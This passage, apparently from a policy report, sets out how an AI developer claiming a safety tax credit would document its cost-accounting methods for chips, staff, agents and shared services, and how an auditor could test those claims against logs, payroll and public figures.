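Most AI developers will not already know the Pentagon's model. Contracts for commercial products and services are exempt from the standards whatever their size, so a developer that sells the government the same service it sells to everyone else may never have filed a Disclosure Statement. A statement for a safety credit could be a few pages long if it covered only the costs in the claim.

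| Item | What the developer would write | Records that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | What counts as one safety project, who approves it and which tests are product costs | Dated project plans, account-opening records, legal and contractual test requirements |
| Chip-hours | Whether it counts reserved or used hours, and how it treats crashed runs and leftover capacity | Raw scheduler logs, chip activity data, causes of crashes |
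| Price of a chip-hour | Which costs go in, how long chips last, how it weights old and new chips and who pays for idle ones | Invoices, equipment register, depreciation schedule, dates when racks entered service |
| Staff time | How it measures the time of each group and which pay it counts | Payroll, sampling replies, code changes, stock grant records |
| AI agents | How it assigns runs to projects and charges for human review | Run logs showing who or what started each run, instructions containing account codes, review times |
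| Shared services | What is in the pool, and the allocation base or flat rate | General ledger, headcount, request tickets |
| Direct or indirect | The criterion for each cost that can be either | All ledger entries for the same supplier or job title |
| Base models | How it estimates the extra cost of safety's requests, and over how many years it spreads that cost | Requests filed before training, training plans, data invoices, a schedule of earlier claims |
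| Dealings with affiliates | The prices for chips, staff and model access | Contracts, internal invoices, market prices |
| Changes | What changed, when and why, with both years recalculated | Earlier versions of the statement, old logs, calculations by both methods |

An auditor could begin by checking that the hypothetical developer's hours for safety, capabilities research, base-model training, customers and idle time add up to the cluster's 400 million, and that its costs add up to $1,800 million. If a cost appeared in both the safety account and the shared pool, total costs would be too high, unless the company had also left something out.

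She could then recalculate the claim for one month from the logs and payroll, following only the statement. If she arrived at a different figure, either the company hadn't followed its method or the statement was too vague to produce a single figure. She could check whether the labels were right by tracing a sample of jobs back to their project plans. The sample should include jobs from outside the safety accounts, because some of them may share costs with safety work that the company has charged twice, once in its claim and once elsewhere.

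The developer's other published figures provide another check. If it tells the public that safety takes 6% of its research compute but tells the tax authority 12%, the difference between the two definitions should explain the gap. The developer could also publish its statement of methods without revealing the size of its cluster, because the quantities appear only in the tax return. Competitors and outside researchers could then object to a strange allocation base before the developer had used it for years.

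All of this depends on keeping the raw logs and not just monthly totals, because a total calculated under the old method usually can't be converted to the new one. If the credit were based on a comparison with the previous year, the developer would need to keep logs for two years, plus however long the tax authority has to audit the later claim. If the comparison were with a three-year average, the developer would need to keep them for four years plus the audit period.
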